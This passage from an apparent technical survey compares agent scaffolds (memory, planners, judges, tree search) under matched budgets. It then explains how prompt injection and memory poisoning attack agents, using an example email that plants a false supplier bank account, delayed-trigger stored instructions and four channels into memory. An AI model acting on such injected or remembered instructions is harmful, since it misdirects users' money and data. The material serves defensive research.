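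### How well the result holds up

The budget match was only approximate, because Hajimiri and colleagues set it with the step limit. An agent stops when it declares the task finished, so its token use cannot be fixed exactly in advance. With Gemini and Qwen, the mismatch put the plain agent at a disadvantage, since it used fewer tokens on average than every module. With GPT-5.4-mini, the mismatch sometimes favoured the plain agent. On the Reddit site, the plain agent used 96.2K tokens per task and the modules used between 69.2K and 87.2K, so its lead there is not a budget-matched result.

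Pruning may also have favored the plain agent in the main test, since the modules did not have it. The researchers also ran the plain agent without pruning on all four sites with Gemini. Its average, weighted by the number of tasks per site, was 45.4% at 82.7K tokens with 15 steps. ReasoningBank averaged 39.33% at 82.6K, so the plain agent was still six points ahead with almost the same number of tokens. Giving the modules pruned pages on the shopping site did not reverse the result either. ASI with Qwen came closest, at 45.81% against the plain agent's 45.99%, but it used about 30% more tokens.

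The same data qualify the claim that the modules' gains disappear under a fair budget, because with Gemini the modules had no overall gain even before budgets were matched. With 10 steps and no pruning, the plain agent averaged 41.4% at 72.7K tokens, about the same success rate as ASI, the best module. The site for managing the online shop is a clearer example of a disappearing gain. ASI solved 52.75% of tasks there, compared with 48.72% for the ten-step plain agent, but it used 139.4K tokens. With 15 steps, the plain agent solved 57.14% using 119.8K.

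Raising the limits barely changed the ranking. On three sites with Qwen, the plain agent with 20 steps averaged 48.6% at 106.2K tokens, and ASI with 15 steps averaged 47.4% at 145.6K. ReasoningBank is the hardest module to judge because it ran on its own code and used a temperature of 0.7, while the other agents used 0.

The study did not test modules built in advance, where a company pays once for a library and uses it many times. Its tasks also rarely depend on earlier ones. An agent that looks up a product gains little from remembering last week's search, but the invoice agent may need to know that Halden splits its bills in two. If that fact exists only in a past conversation, extra steps will not help. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that depend on earlier ones could favour memory. Their evidence is strong for memory built during a test of mostly separate web tasks, but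 it provides little information about assistants that serve the same user for months.

### Limits on every run

A hard cap makes it certain that two budgets match. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) capped both tool calls and output tokens for agents that answer questions by searching documents. The tightest level allowed one call and 100 tokens, and the loosest allowed three calls and 500 tokens. For all five methods compared, any answer that exceeded either cap counted as failed.

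No method scored best at every budget. Fang and colleagues' method, which estimates the value of each action relative to how much of the budget it uses, had the best score or tied for it in 9 of 16 combinations of question set and budget with the model Qwen3-32B. It did best under tight budgets, and a rival called BATS was often strong under looser ones. A larger budget sometimes lowered the score. On one question set, Fang and colleagues' method scored 0.60 out of 1 with two calls and 300 tokens, but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. A test at a single budget could favour either method, so Fang and colleagues were right to report results at four budgets.

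Their caps don't count input tokens, which would matter a lot for web agents. In the shopping test described above, the plain agent wrote about 500 tokens per task and AWM wrote about 600, including its module calls. They would look nearly equal under an output cap, although AWM used 55% more tokens in total.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Atlassian, makes the budget part of the task. Every action uses a set number of budget units, such as 18 for a local search, 260 for a deep research tool and 520 for calling a human. A run succeeds only if the answer is correct, the agent consulted the necessary evidence and the total stayed within budget. Some of the 304 tasks require an action that uses many units, while for others a low-unit action is enough.

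Three models that called the priced tools directly succeeded on only 3.9% to 24.0% of tasks. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the budget 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 spent the least per task, but it often gave up or guessed, so it had the highest cost per success. A scripted agent that always bought deep research, and had access to the answers, succeeded on 76.3% of tasks overall but on only 12.2% in the group designed to reward saving. Because an overall average can hide such a weakness, Wu and colleagues report the worse of an agent's scores on two groups of tasks, one that rewards saving and one that more often rewards spending.

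The prices are invented units, and each model attempted each task once, so the results do not predict a real bill. On 115 questions that required deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units, Wu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's budget from 202 to 370 and then to 644. The model used the research tool in zero runs at the first budget, one at the second and three at the third. The larger budgets had almost no effect, so a tester who matches budgets by giving a plain agent a larger allowance has to check that the agent spent it.

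## Planners, judges and search under a fixed budget

A planner uses the inference budget to write steps that the agent may not follow, a judge uses it to assess a finished attempt, and search uses it to run several attempts, most of which are discarded. Whether these uses are worth the tokens depends largely on how accurate the judge is and whether anyone can undo a failed attempt.

### Dividing twelve steps among four subtasks

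In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) gave a small language model questions that take four linked facts to answer. One asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent could search 20 paragraphs and read one at a time, with a limit of 12 steps per attempt.

In some configurations, a planner first split the question into subtasks. Four subtasks that share 12 steps get three each, which is just enough to search, read a paragraph and submit a result. One badly worded search could use up a subtask's whole share. Of the 12 runs that carried out a plan, one gave the right answer. Of 15 runs that treated the question as a single task, 12 did. The planned runs also took more steps, 15.6 on average against 10.9. (Averages can exceed 12 because a rejected answer led to another attempt.)

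Planning also let early mistakes spread. On the Cabot question, the first subtask correctly placed Esparza's birth in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second returned the wrong navigator, the third started from that result and returned James Cook, and the fourth ran out of steps. Each intermediate result looked plausible by itself because it was the right kind of answer and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. However, no configuration answered this question in any run, so the plan wasn't the only obstacle.

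The pilot is too small to support a general success rate for planning. It used five questions and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most configurations were run twice at temperature zero, so the second run added little evidence. Afoud and Wu report that the repeats gave identical results. That cannot be quite right for the main planned configuration, which had one correct answer in ten runs, because two identical passes would give an even number of correct answers.

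The configuration, rather than random assignment, also determined whether a run used a plan, and five of the 15 unplanned runs had no plan only because a judge had rejected every plan the model wrote. The most useful comparison is between two configurations that answered the same five questions with the same checks on their answers. The one without a planner was right in eight of ten runs, and the one with a planner in one of ten. The three-step shares could plausibly explain much of this difference. A limit of 40 steps might have produced a very different result.

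The pilot also had two configurations with no checks, and neither answered any questions, with or without a planner. In informal runs with larger models, Afoud and Wu found that a planner did help an unchecked agent. They suggest that a plan mainly gives such an agent some discipline, which simple checks can provide with fewer resources.

### Enforcing the plan

A plan can also fail because the agent ignores it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared a plan that the model only reads with a plan that the scaffold enforces. Their system, Planning-as-Routing, asks the model to choose one of four planning modes and then runs the program written for that mode, which they call an executor:

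- Predefined writes a complete list of steps and never changes it.
- Sequential revises the remaining steps after each result.
- Hierarchical splits the task into subgoals and gives each one to a separate worker.
- Search writes up to four competing plans, carries out each one in a freshly reset environment, and lets a judge choose among the results.

They tested these on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 134 tasks, averaged over three runs.

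| How the agent planned | Success | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 1 |
| Plan given only as text | 48.0% | 1 |
| Predefined executor | 55.6% | 1 |
| Sequential executor | 63.3% | 1 |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 1 |
| Search executor | 91.8% | 3.3 |

Giving the agent a plan as text barely helped, and the agent often departed from it. A rule-based checker found that the agent completed the planned steps in order in only 27% of these runs, and in none where the plan had eight or more steps. The checker is rough and agreed only modestly with two human annotators, though they agreed with each other about as little. Plan quality doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because a second model rated the text plans at 2.84 out of 3, higher than the 2.53 it gave to the Search executor's plans, which led to nearly twice as many successes.

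Oota and colleagues attribute the rise from 48% to 92% to executing plans properly, but much of it could come from Search having about three attempts at each task and a judge to choose among them. All the agents had the same limits of 24 environment steps and, by default, 32,768 generated tokens per turn, but the experiments didn't equalise their total tokens. According to the paper's cost analysis, the Hierarchical and Search executors generally used more tokens than the others, mainly because they called the model more often. Token use doesn't fully explain the results, since on ALFWorld Search used fewer tokens than Hierarchical and succeeded more often.

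The Sequential executor gives a better estimate of the value of enforcement. When the model wrote its plan as text, it chose the sequential mode for most ALFWorld tasks, so both conditions mostly involve the same kind of plan and a single attempt. Success was 15 points higher with the executor. This gain is still substantial, but it includes the benefit of revising the plan after each result, and the comparison did not match token use.

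The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software-repair benchmark, the same model solved 36.0% of tasks with a text plan and 44.2% with the Hierarchical executor. Both headline figures use the executor that did best on the tasks being scored, which a company could not know in advance. When the model chose the executor for each ALFWorld task itself, it succeeded on 72.1%. Shuffling its choices among the tasks would have given 74.5%, so the model was no better than chance at matching the kind of plan to the task.

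Three runs of the Hierarchical executor solved 96% of the ALFWorld tasks at least once, while one run of each of the three executors solved 90% at least once. Extra attempts, rather than the variety of plans, can therefore account for the whole benefit of combining executors, so these results don't show that different tasks need different planners.

### What one retry is worth

A judge can improve an agent's success rate only if its verdict changes what happens next. In the simplest case, a rejection leads to one more attempt.

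Suppose the agent succeeds on a task with probability p. The judge passes a good attempt with probability s and a bad one with probability f. If the judge passes the first attempt, the scaffold submits it. Otherwise, the tester restores the environment, and the agent makes a fresh, independent attempt, which the scaffold submits without another check. The chance of success is

P = ps + p × [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

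The first term covers good attempts that pass. The bracket is the chance of a rejection, after which the new attempt succeeds with probability p. Subtracting p, the success rate without a judge, gives

gain = p(1 − p)(s − f)

With p = 0.6, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144, so success rises from 0.60 to 0.744. Out of every 100 first attempts, the judge rejects 34 on average, of which 6 are good and 28 are bad. A task therefore takes an average of 1.34 attempts plus one judgement.

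A judge's pass rate is a poor measure of its value because the gain is proportional to s − f. A judge that passes 90% of good attempts and 90% of bad ones adds nothing. A judge that rejects everything also adds nothing, and it doubles the number of attempts. A perfect judge would raise success to 0.84, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. The gain also depends on how often the agent already succeeds. At p = 0.95, the judge in the example would add less than three percentage points.

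Judging also uses tokens, because the judge may need to read a long transcript. If judging takes a third as many tokens as an attempt, the total is equivalent to about 1.67 attempts per task. A plain agent with the same token budget has no judge to choose between attempts, so it can't use the extra tokens simply by trying again, but it could take more steps within its one attempt.

Some checks don't need a model. In the pilot by Afoud and Wu, fixed code rejected results that were empty, of the wrong type or otherwise malformed. It made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different result that the checks then accepted. The model judges that assessed answers made three rejections, one of which led to such a correction. In that case, the output contained a literal placeholder, which three lines of code could also have caught.

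The pilot's plan judge rejected all five plans it was given, usually because a plan did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plans could not satisfy this objection. The judge improved the results only by accident, because the agent went back to working without a plan after each rejection. The judge was the same small model that had written the plans, so a stronger one might do better.

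### Retrying after the records have changed

The formula for one retry assumes that the second attempt starts from the original state. Without a reset, it starts from whatever the first attempt left behind. Let q₁ be the chance that the records end up correct when the judge has rejected a good first attempt, and q₂ the chance when it has rejected a bad one. Then

P = ps + p(1 − s)q₁ + (1 − p)(1 − f)q₂

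With the same numbers as before, this is 0.54 + 0.06q₁ + 0.28q₂. A reset makes both q₁ and q₂ equal to 0.6, which gives 0.744 again.

Suppose the invoice agent pays Halden Paper correctly and the judge wrongly rejects the attempt. An agent that starts over will pay twice, so q₁ is zero. A careful agent would see that invoice 1043 is already paid and stop, which would bring q₁ close to 1. A bad first attempt is harder to repair. If the agent paid a stranger, a correct second payment still leaves €2,400 in the wrong account.

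If q₁ is 0 and q₂ is 0.1, success falls to 0.568, below the 0.60 the agent would achieve without a judge. With q₁ at 0, retrying breaks even only when q₂ reaches about 0.21. A judge that helps in a benchmark with free resets can therefore reduce success in a live accounts system, even though its verdicts are equally accurate in both.

A company can avoid part of the problem by running the judge before the payment is made. The judge could compare the proposed account with the supplier table while rejecting the call is still harmless. But it would be assessing an intended action, and some failures appear only in the resulting records.

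### Judges that can read the records

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes *SelfSuite*, a Microsoft system in which an agent writes its own judges. For each workplace, the agent's model wrote one to three judges using a description of the workplace, its written policy, the tool definitions and three sample requests without answers. One judge might check the final records, for example, and another might look for unwanted side effects. The judges stayed fixed throughout the test.

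After each attempt, the scaffold looks up the records that the task concerns and gives them to the judges, along with the transcript and a list of the request's requirements. This is read-only verification, which lets the judges compare the agent's claims with the records but not change anything. A judge with write access could repair the agent's mistake or add one of its own, and the result would count as the agent's in the final-state check.

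If the judges reject the attempt, the system turns their reasons into one piece of advice, and the agent tries the task again. If only one attempt passes, the system submits it. If neither passes, the system submits the first unless the second scores at least 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing between attempts requires a separate copy of the records for each. With a simulated customer, the second attempt also restarts the conversation, which a shop could not reasonably ask of a real customer. The system also stores lessons from earlier tasks and includes the five most relevant ones in the prompt.

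The main test used GPT-5.5 on 25 τ²-bench tasks and 25 AppWorld tasks, repeated five times with different tasks. The strongest competitor was Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which builds a written playbook from experience. Each system also had a version that received the benchmark's verdicts on ten practice tasks per workplace, to imitate an expert who checks the agent's early work. The practice tasks did not count towards the scores.

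| Agent | τ²-bench | AppWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, one attempt | 74.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| SelfSuite, no verdicts | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| SelfSuite, ten verdicts | 79.2% | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| ACE, no verdicts | 71.2% | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| ACE, ten verdicts | 77.6% | 90.4% | 84.0% |

SelfSuite without verdicts scored six points higher than the plain agent, but the 95% interval for the difference, −0.3 to 12.3 points, includes zero. With ten verdicts, it led by eight points, and the interval, 2.2 to 13.8, excludes zero. SelfSuite and ACE scored about the same when both had the verdicts. ACE did best on AppWorld, where the agent's code often fails visibly, which gives any learning system feedback even without verdicts.

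On a second set of tasks, SelfSuite scored 89.5% and the plain agent 81.7%. Removing the retry lowered SelfSuite's score by 7.8 points, to exactly the plain agent's average, so the memory, the list of requirements and the remaining machinery added nothing measurable without the retry. On the τ²-bench tasks, removing the retry lowered its score by 14.9 points, which put SelfSuite below both the plain agent and ACE.

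Asgari and colleagues also replaced the separate judges with a single general critic that had no list of requirements, and found no clear difference. A plain agent with two attempts and one simple judge might therefore do about as well. This is the most important comparison missing from the study, which gave the plain agent only one attempt.

### What SelfSuite spends, and what it misses

The paper gives no token counts, and Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not equalise costs, but the share of tasks retried gives some idea of the expense. In single runs on whole benchmarks, the judges written without verdicts triggered a second attempt on 56% to 100% of tasks, depending on the workplace. This is an average of 1.56 to 2 attempts per task, not counting the calls that judge attempts, list requirements and rank lessons.

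These judges were extremely strict. At the airline desk, they passed 6% of the tasks, while the agent had succeeded on 66%. Their strictness did little damage because the system could still submit the first attempt after a rejection, so a wrong rejection mostly wasted tokens instead of losing a good result. By the formula for one retry, a judge like this should be nearly worthless, because it rejects most good attempts too. Yet success rose from 62.0% on the first attempt to 66.0% at the airline desk, and from 70.2% to 76.3% at the telecom desk. On the easier half of AppWorld, it fell from 90.5% to 89.9%.

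The judges adjusted with ten verdicts led to fewer retries, on 20% to 39% of tasks, and raised success by 1.0 to 4.6 points. They wrongly rejected about a quarter of successful attempts and wrongly passed between 13% and 53% of failed ones. The telecom desk had the lowest rate of wrong passes and the largest gain, as the formula predicts.

The actual gain at the telecom desk was 4.6 points, which is smaller than the formula predicts. With s at about 0.75, f at 0.13 and first-attempt success between 70% and 85%, the formula gives a gain of 8 to 13 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that difficulty varies between tasks. If an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, p(1 − p) is zero for every task, and a retry gains nothing however good the judge is. SelfSuite also differs from the simple model because it gives advice before the second attempt and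 can keep the first.

The system often produced a correct attempt but submitted an incorrect one. With the adjusted judges, choosing a correct attempt whenever one existed would have added another 4.6 points at the telecom desk, 4.3 at the shop and 2.0 at the airline. In one run with Claude Opus 4.8 at the telecom desk, the gap was 18.4 points. The judges in that run scored failed attempts slightly higher than successful ones.

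### More candidates and the same judge

Search generates several candidates, executes them and selects one. Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate is good, which for k full attempts is pass@k. The success rate that matters to a user also depends on selecting a good candidate.

Suppose the judge from the earlier example (s = 0.9, f = 0.3) assesses k independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success. The scaffold submits a random attempt from those the judge passes, or from all k if the judge passes none.

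| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds | The submitted one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 81.8% |

Coverage approaches 100%, but the success rate of the submitted attempt levels off at

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.54 / 0.66 = 0.818

This is the share of passing attempts that are good. More attempts supply more good candidates, but also more bad ones that the judge passes. Doubling the attempts from five to ten adds about 0.3 points. On a harder task, with p = 0.2, the same judge could never raise success above 43%. A judge that ranks attempts by a reliable score could do better, but its success rate is also limited if some bad attempts consistently receive high scores.

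Oota and colleagues measured coverage and selection separately. They ran the plain agent three times per task, resetting the environment before each run, and had the Search executor's judge choose one of the three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | One plain run | Judge's choice of three | At least one of three succeeds | Search executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
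| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |

On WebArena with DeepSeek-V4, three attempts raised coverage by 14 points, but the attempts the judge chose did no better than a single run. The same judge, however, captured most of the available gain on SWE-bench with Qwen3.6.

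The ALFWorld result for DeepSeek-V4 is the best evidence that planning itself can help. A perfect judge choosing among the three plain attempts could have reached only 60%, while Search reached 92%. The Search executor must therefore have produced better candidates, perhaps because its plans sent the agent to different places. On SWE-bench, however, three plain attempts with a judge slightly outperformed Search with both models.

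The comparison is only roughly matched. With DeepSeek-V4, Search averaged 3.3 candidates per task on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebArena, against three for the plain agent. The experiment also didn't equalise the number of tokens used in each attempt. The extra attempt matters on WebArena, where Search led the judged plain runs by 13 points with DeepSeek-V4, but the difference in attempts on ALFWorld is too small to explain a 39-point lead.

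### Choosing where to spend the next step

Full attempts are a wasteful way to search if an early step has already gone wrong. Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, which Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, designed for answering questions, decides after every step which line of inquiry to continue. Each line is a branch of a tree, and each point on it holds the question, the searches so far and their results. One step of the search goes as follows:

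1. The scaffold picks a point in the tree, favouring those with high values.
2. The model takes one action from there, usually a search of Wikipedia.
3. The same model, now acting as a judge, estimates how much the result helped. It gives a change between −4 and +4 on a ten-point scale, and the scaffold adds this to the previous value.
4. If the value rose, the branch continues. If it did not, the model must try a different approach. Once the value reaches 8 out of 10, the model answers.

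Asking about the change helps because models tend to overrate their own progress, and because a redundant search should get no credit even on a promising branch.

The remaining budget determines how strongly the scaffold favours high values. If r is the fraction of the budget left, it picks a point of value V with a probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

Here r is the fraction of the tool-call budget or the output-token budget that remains, whichever is smaller. If two points have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the scaffold picks the better one 67% of the time at the start, when r is 1, and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget is left and the exponent is 4. The agent therefore explores early and favors the most promising points later. If the budget is nearly gone and there is still no answer, the model has to answer from the most promising point.

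Li and colleagues compared the tree search with running separate attempts and submitting the most common answer. Both methods had hard caps of 5, 10 or 20 tool calls, with matching caps on output tokens, including the judge's. Across four question sets, including the one the VReAct pilot used, the tree search with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% of questions correctly with five tool calls. Separate attempts reached 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with 20. With Qwen3-30B, the tree search reached 38.6% with five calls, while separate attempts stayed at about 29% at every budget because the model kept repeating the same mistakes.

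Removing parts of the method with GPT-OSS-20B, at a cap of ten calls, gave these average scores:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts with a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree with random choice of where to continue | 21.5% |
| Tree with the judge's values | 30.9% |
| Tree with values and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Tree search without a judge did worse than separate attempts because it spread a small budget over branches it never finished. With the judge's values, it did better than separate attempts, and the budget rule added another eight points.

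The comparison with separate attempts may still unfairly favor the tree search. The tree search starts with a plan that takes the budget into account and can force an answer before the budget runs out. The voting method, as described, counts only attempts that finish, so with five tool calls it may have had very few votes. A single-attempt agent that knows its budget and must answer within it would be a stronger baseline. The caps also exclude input tokens, but these matter less here than usual because paid searches make up over 90% of the cost per question, by the paper's estimate.

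Li and colleagues also prove that the search will reach an answer with any desired probability, given a large enough budget. This theorem is a much weaker reason to use the method than the experiments, because it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, it assumes that some path makes steady progress by the judge's scores, and the required budget can be enormous. If three successful steps are needed, there are ten candidate points, values range from 0.1 to 1 and the exponent never exceeds 4, the bound requires about 1.3 million steps for a 95% guarantee.

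### Why search needs resets

Tree search works smoothly on these questions because searching Wikipedia changes nothing. The agent can abandon a branch and go back five steps by restoring only the text in its context window. Li and colleagues leave environments with irreversible actions to future work.

The invoice agent doesn't have this freedom. If one branch pays Halden from the current account and another tries the reserve account, the second must start from records in which invoice 1043 is still unpaid. Otherwise the agent may pay twice, or the judge may credit the second branch with a payment the first one made. When search branches after each step, a clean copy per candidate isn't enough. The scaffold must be able to restore the state at any point in the tree, either from a saved snapshot or by replaying every action up to that point.

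Replaying works only if the same actions always have the same effects. That holds for the databases in τ-bench but not for a simulated customer, who may answer differently the second time. The scaffold would have to restore the conversation as well as the records. It would also have to restore the agent's own memory, or a lesson written on a discarded branch could influence the others.

A company can still use search in a live system if it limits what the branches can do. The agent might explore several ways of confirming Halden's bank details, using only calls that read records, and let a judge compare the findings before the agent makes one payment. It could also try complete plans on a copy of the accounts and then carry out the best one in the live system. The copy will be out of date if a clerk pays the invoice in the meantime, so the agent should check the invoice's live status again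 just before paying.

### Making the comparison fair

One success rate and one token total are not enough to evaluate a scaffold that combines planning, judging and search. Experiment reports should list the tokens used for planning, acting and judging separately, along with the number of attempts executed and environments restored. They should also give both coverage and the success rate of the submitted attempts. A large gap between the two means that a better judge would help, and low coverage means that the agent needs to generate better attempts.

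The totals should also match, and Planning-as-Routing shows that equal caps do not ensure this. A budget-matched baseline for SelfSuite would be a plain agent with a second attempt and one simple judge. For a planner without a judge, it would be a plain agent with more steps.

Both agents should also have the same opportunity to reset the accounts. If the search agent can reset them four times, the plain agent should have four attempts and the same judge to choose among them. A tester who wants to know how the agents would perform on live accounts should also run a version in which neither agent can reset anything.

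Finally, the scaffold must not have access to the grader. Its judge can read the request, the policy and the current records, since a careful employee could read them. It must not see the answer key, hidden tests or the official score. The same rule applies to choosing settings. Picking the best of four executors on the tasks that determine the final score uses the grader's verdicts indirectly, so designers should choose on one set of tasks and report results on another. If a few verdicts are available for practice tasks, every system should receive them, as SelfSuite and ACE did.

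If the model that grades a benchmark also serves as the judge during search, the search will favour attempts that exploit that model's mistakes, and the score can rise without any improvement in the work. Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk, and having people check a sample of the submitted attempts can show whether it remains.

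## How memory poisoning differs from single-turn prompt injection

The tests described so far give the agent harmless records. A real mailbox also contains messages from strangers, some of whom want to misuse the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is dangerous because a language model takes in everything as text and has no formal way to separate instructions from data. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore affect the model much as a sentence from the finance manager would.

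In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and those instructions redirect what the agent does. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's memory, where it influences later sessions. The two overlap because an attacker may use prompt injection to put that content there.

### Both attacks on the invoice agent

Suppose a stranger emails the company a message with a hidden instruction to pay Halden's invoices into another account. When the manager asks the agent to pay invoice 1043, the agent's search returns the stranger's message along with the genuine invoice, and the model obeys the hidden instruction. The stranger's text is in the context window when the model outputs the `pay_invoice` call with the wrong account. If the model had ignored the text, the attack would have failed, and the next session would have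 started without the text.

Researchers often call this a single-turn attack, but "single-session" is more accurate because the agent may make many tool calls before it does any harm.

Memory poisoning takes longer, as in the earlier example of the note about Halden's new bank account. Suppose a stranger sent Monday's email, and the manager had asked only for a summary of the inbox. The agent summarizes the inbox accurately and pays nobody that day. Every email it reads on Friday is genuine, but it uses the stored account number and pays the stranger €2,400, even if somebody deleted Monday's email on Wednesday.

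Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split such an attack into three conditions. In the notation used earlier, with m as the false note (or a reworded version of it), t as Monday's session and u as Friday's, they are:

- write: m ∈ M_t
- retrieval: m ∈ R(M_{u−1}, request)
- action: in session u, the agent does what the attacker wanted

Memory poisoning succeeds only if all three conditions hold, so the attacker has more ways to fail than in a single session, where the agent only has to read the text and act on it.

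### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks and attackers' goals. At the bank, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while an attacker wants it to send money to another account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The original version had 629 pairs: 40 × 6 for the office suite, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank. The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

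After each run, fixed code checks the environment state to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model graders because an injection that fools the agent might fool the grader too. In 2024, the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Those models are now old, but *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) still used the benchmark to compare 13 models.

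*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) covers a shorter part of the run. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts as though the agent had already made the right tool call and received a result containing the hostile instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful one. For data theft, the agent must also send the data to the attacker after receiving a tool result made up by GPT-4. An agent that used GPT-4 with a tool-use prompt followed the attacker in 24% of valid runs, compared with about 7% for a version of GPT-4 trained to call tools. Debenedetti and colleagues object that this design skips the agent's planning, since the agent never has to find the content.

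Neither benchmark measures what happens after the session in which the agent reads the hostile text. Suppose the invoice agent reads the stranger's email, pays Halden correctly and stores the false account number. AgentDojo would record a completed task and a failed attack, which is the best possible result.

Yang and colleagues examined this gap by joining AgentDojo tasks into series of sessions with a shared memory. In one configuration, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 4% of the sessions in which it first read the injected text, but in 30% of the series it did so in at least one later session. The second figure reflects more opportunities, because each series has many later sessions, but a tester who stopped after the first session would still have missed most of the harm. A high attack success rate on AgentDojo is also poor evidence that an attack would work through memory,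 because the memory system may never store the injected text.

### The two attacks compared

| | Prompt injection in one session | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the context window when the harm occurs | The attacker's own text | Whatever the memory system kept, often reworded |
| Delay between reading and harm | Usually minutes | Days or weeks, with any number of sessions between |
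| Exposures needed | One for each affected session | One successful write can affect many sessions |
| Apparent source | An email, file or web page | The user's preferences or the agent's own notes |
| What a filter on incoming content can see | The hostile text, before the harm | The hostile text in the first session, and only harmless content in the later one |
| What stops further harm | Ending the session and removing the content | Removing the stored entry and everything derived from it |

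Prompt injection and memory poisoning both require something hostile in the context window when the harm occurs, since a model can act on a memory only if retrieval puts it there. They differ mainly in how it gets there. In a prompt injection, a tool returns it, for example inside an email from a stranger. In memory poisoning, the company's own memory system supplies it, perhaps without any sign of who sent it. Dash and colleagues write that an injected instruction has to be in the active context every time it takes effect, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. This is true of the attacker's original text, which doesn't have to be in context again after the write.

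This can give the text more authority than it had in the email. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a 2025 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Amazon's platform for building agents. The platform summarises each session and places the summary among the agent's system instructions in later sessions. A sentence from a web page can therefore end up where the developer's instructions normally go.

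The delay also helps the attacker choose a better moment. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies stored instructions that have no effect until the user mentions taxes, health or another sensitive subject, when the agent has something worth stealing. An ordinary injection takes effect in whatever session the agent reads it. But waiting is risky, because the attacker gets no confirmation that the agent stored anything, and the entry may disappear in a later summary or never match a request.

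A filter that scans incoming emails can catch the invoice attack only on Monday. Piet and colleagues note that the session that retrieves a poisoned entry may never trigger an injection detector. The company could also scan retrieved memories, but by Friday the text may be an ordinary note about a supplier's bank account.

Memory poisoning is also harder to clean up. Deleting the stranger's email ends a prompt injection, though it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. After memory poisoning, the company has to find the false note and any summaries that include it. Yang and colleagues found that poison can also spread to new entries, for example when an agent acts on a poisoned memory and then records what it did. Some memory systems don't let users inspect the store, so users might not know there is anything to delete.

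### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four kinds of memory write, described earlier, and an attacker can use any of them. Each has a trigger that starts the write and something that determines what the agent stores.

| Channel | Trigger | What decides the content | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself | An email asks the agent to remember Halden's "new" account |
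| Standing retention policy | Content that seems to fit the developer's policy | The model's judgement | The policy is to keep useful facts about suppliers, and an email mentions a new account |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | The summary of Monday's session includes the new account |
| Experience to procedure | A finished job, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The model's view of what is reusable | The agent saves its payment steps, including one that a stranger's email suggested |

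Dash and colleagues call a write that follows an explicit instruction a direct write, and they call writes through the other three channels inferred writes. The channel depends on what triggered the write, regardless of its content. For example, if the manager asks the agent to turn today's payment into a reusable procedure, the write is direct because the request is an explicit instruction.

A standing policy for what to save to memory is vulnerable when it is vague. If a developer tells the agent to save anything relevant or important, the model has to decide what qualifies, and a false fact about a supplier can seem as relevant as a true one. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact policy, since most assistants save similar kinds of information.

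During compaction, the model condenses the user's requests, tool results and older memories together, usually under a prompt that does not ask it to separate trusted from untrusted text. The model may give repeated claims more weight, so a claim that appears in several documents is more likely to be kept. Outside content also takes up space in the context window, so outsiders have some influence over when compaction happens.

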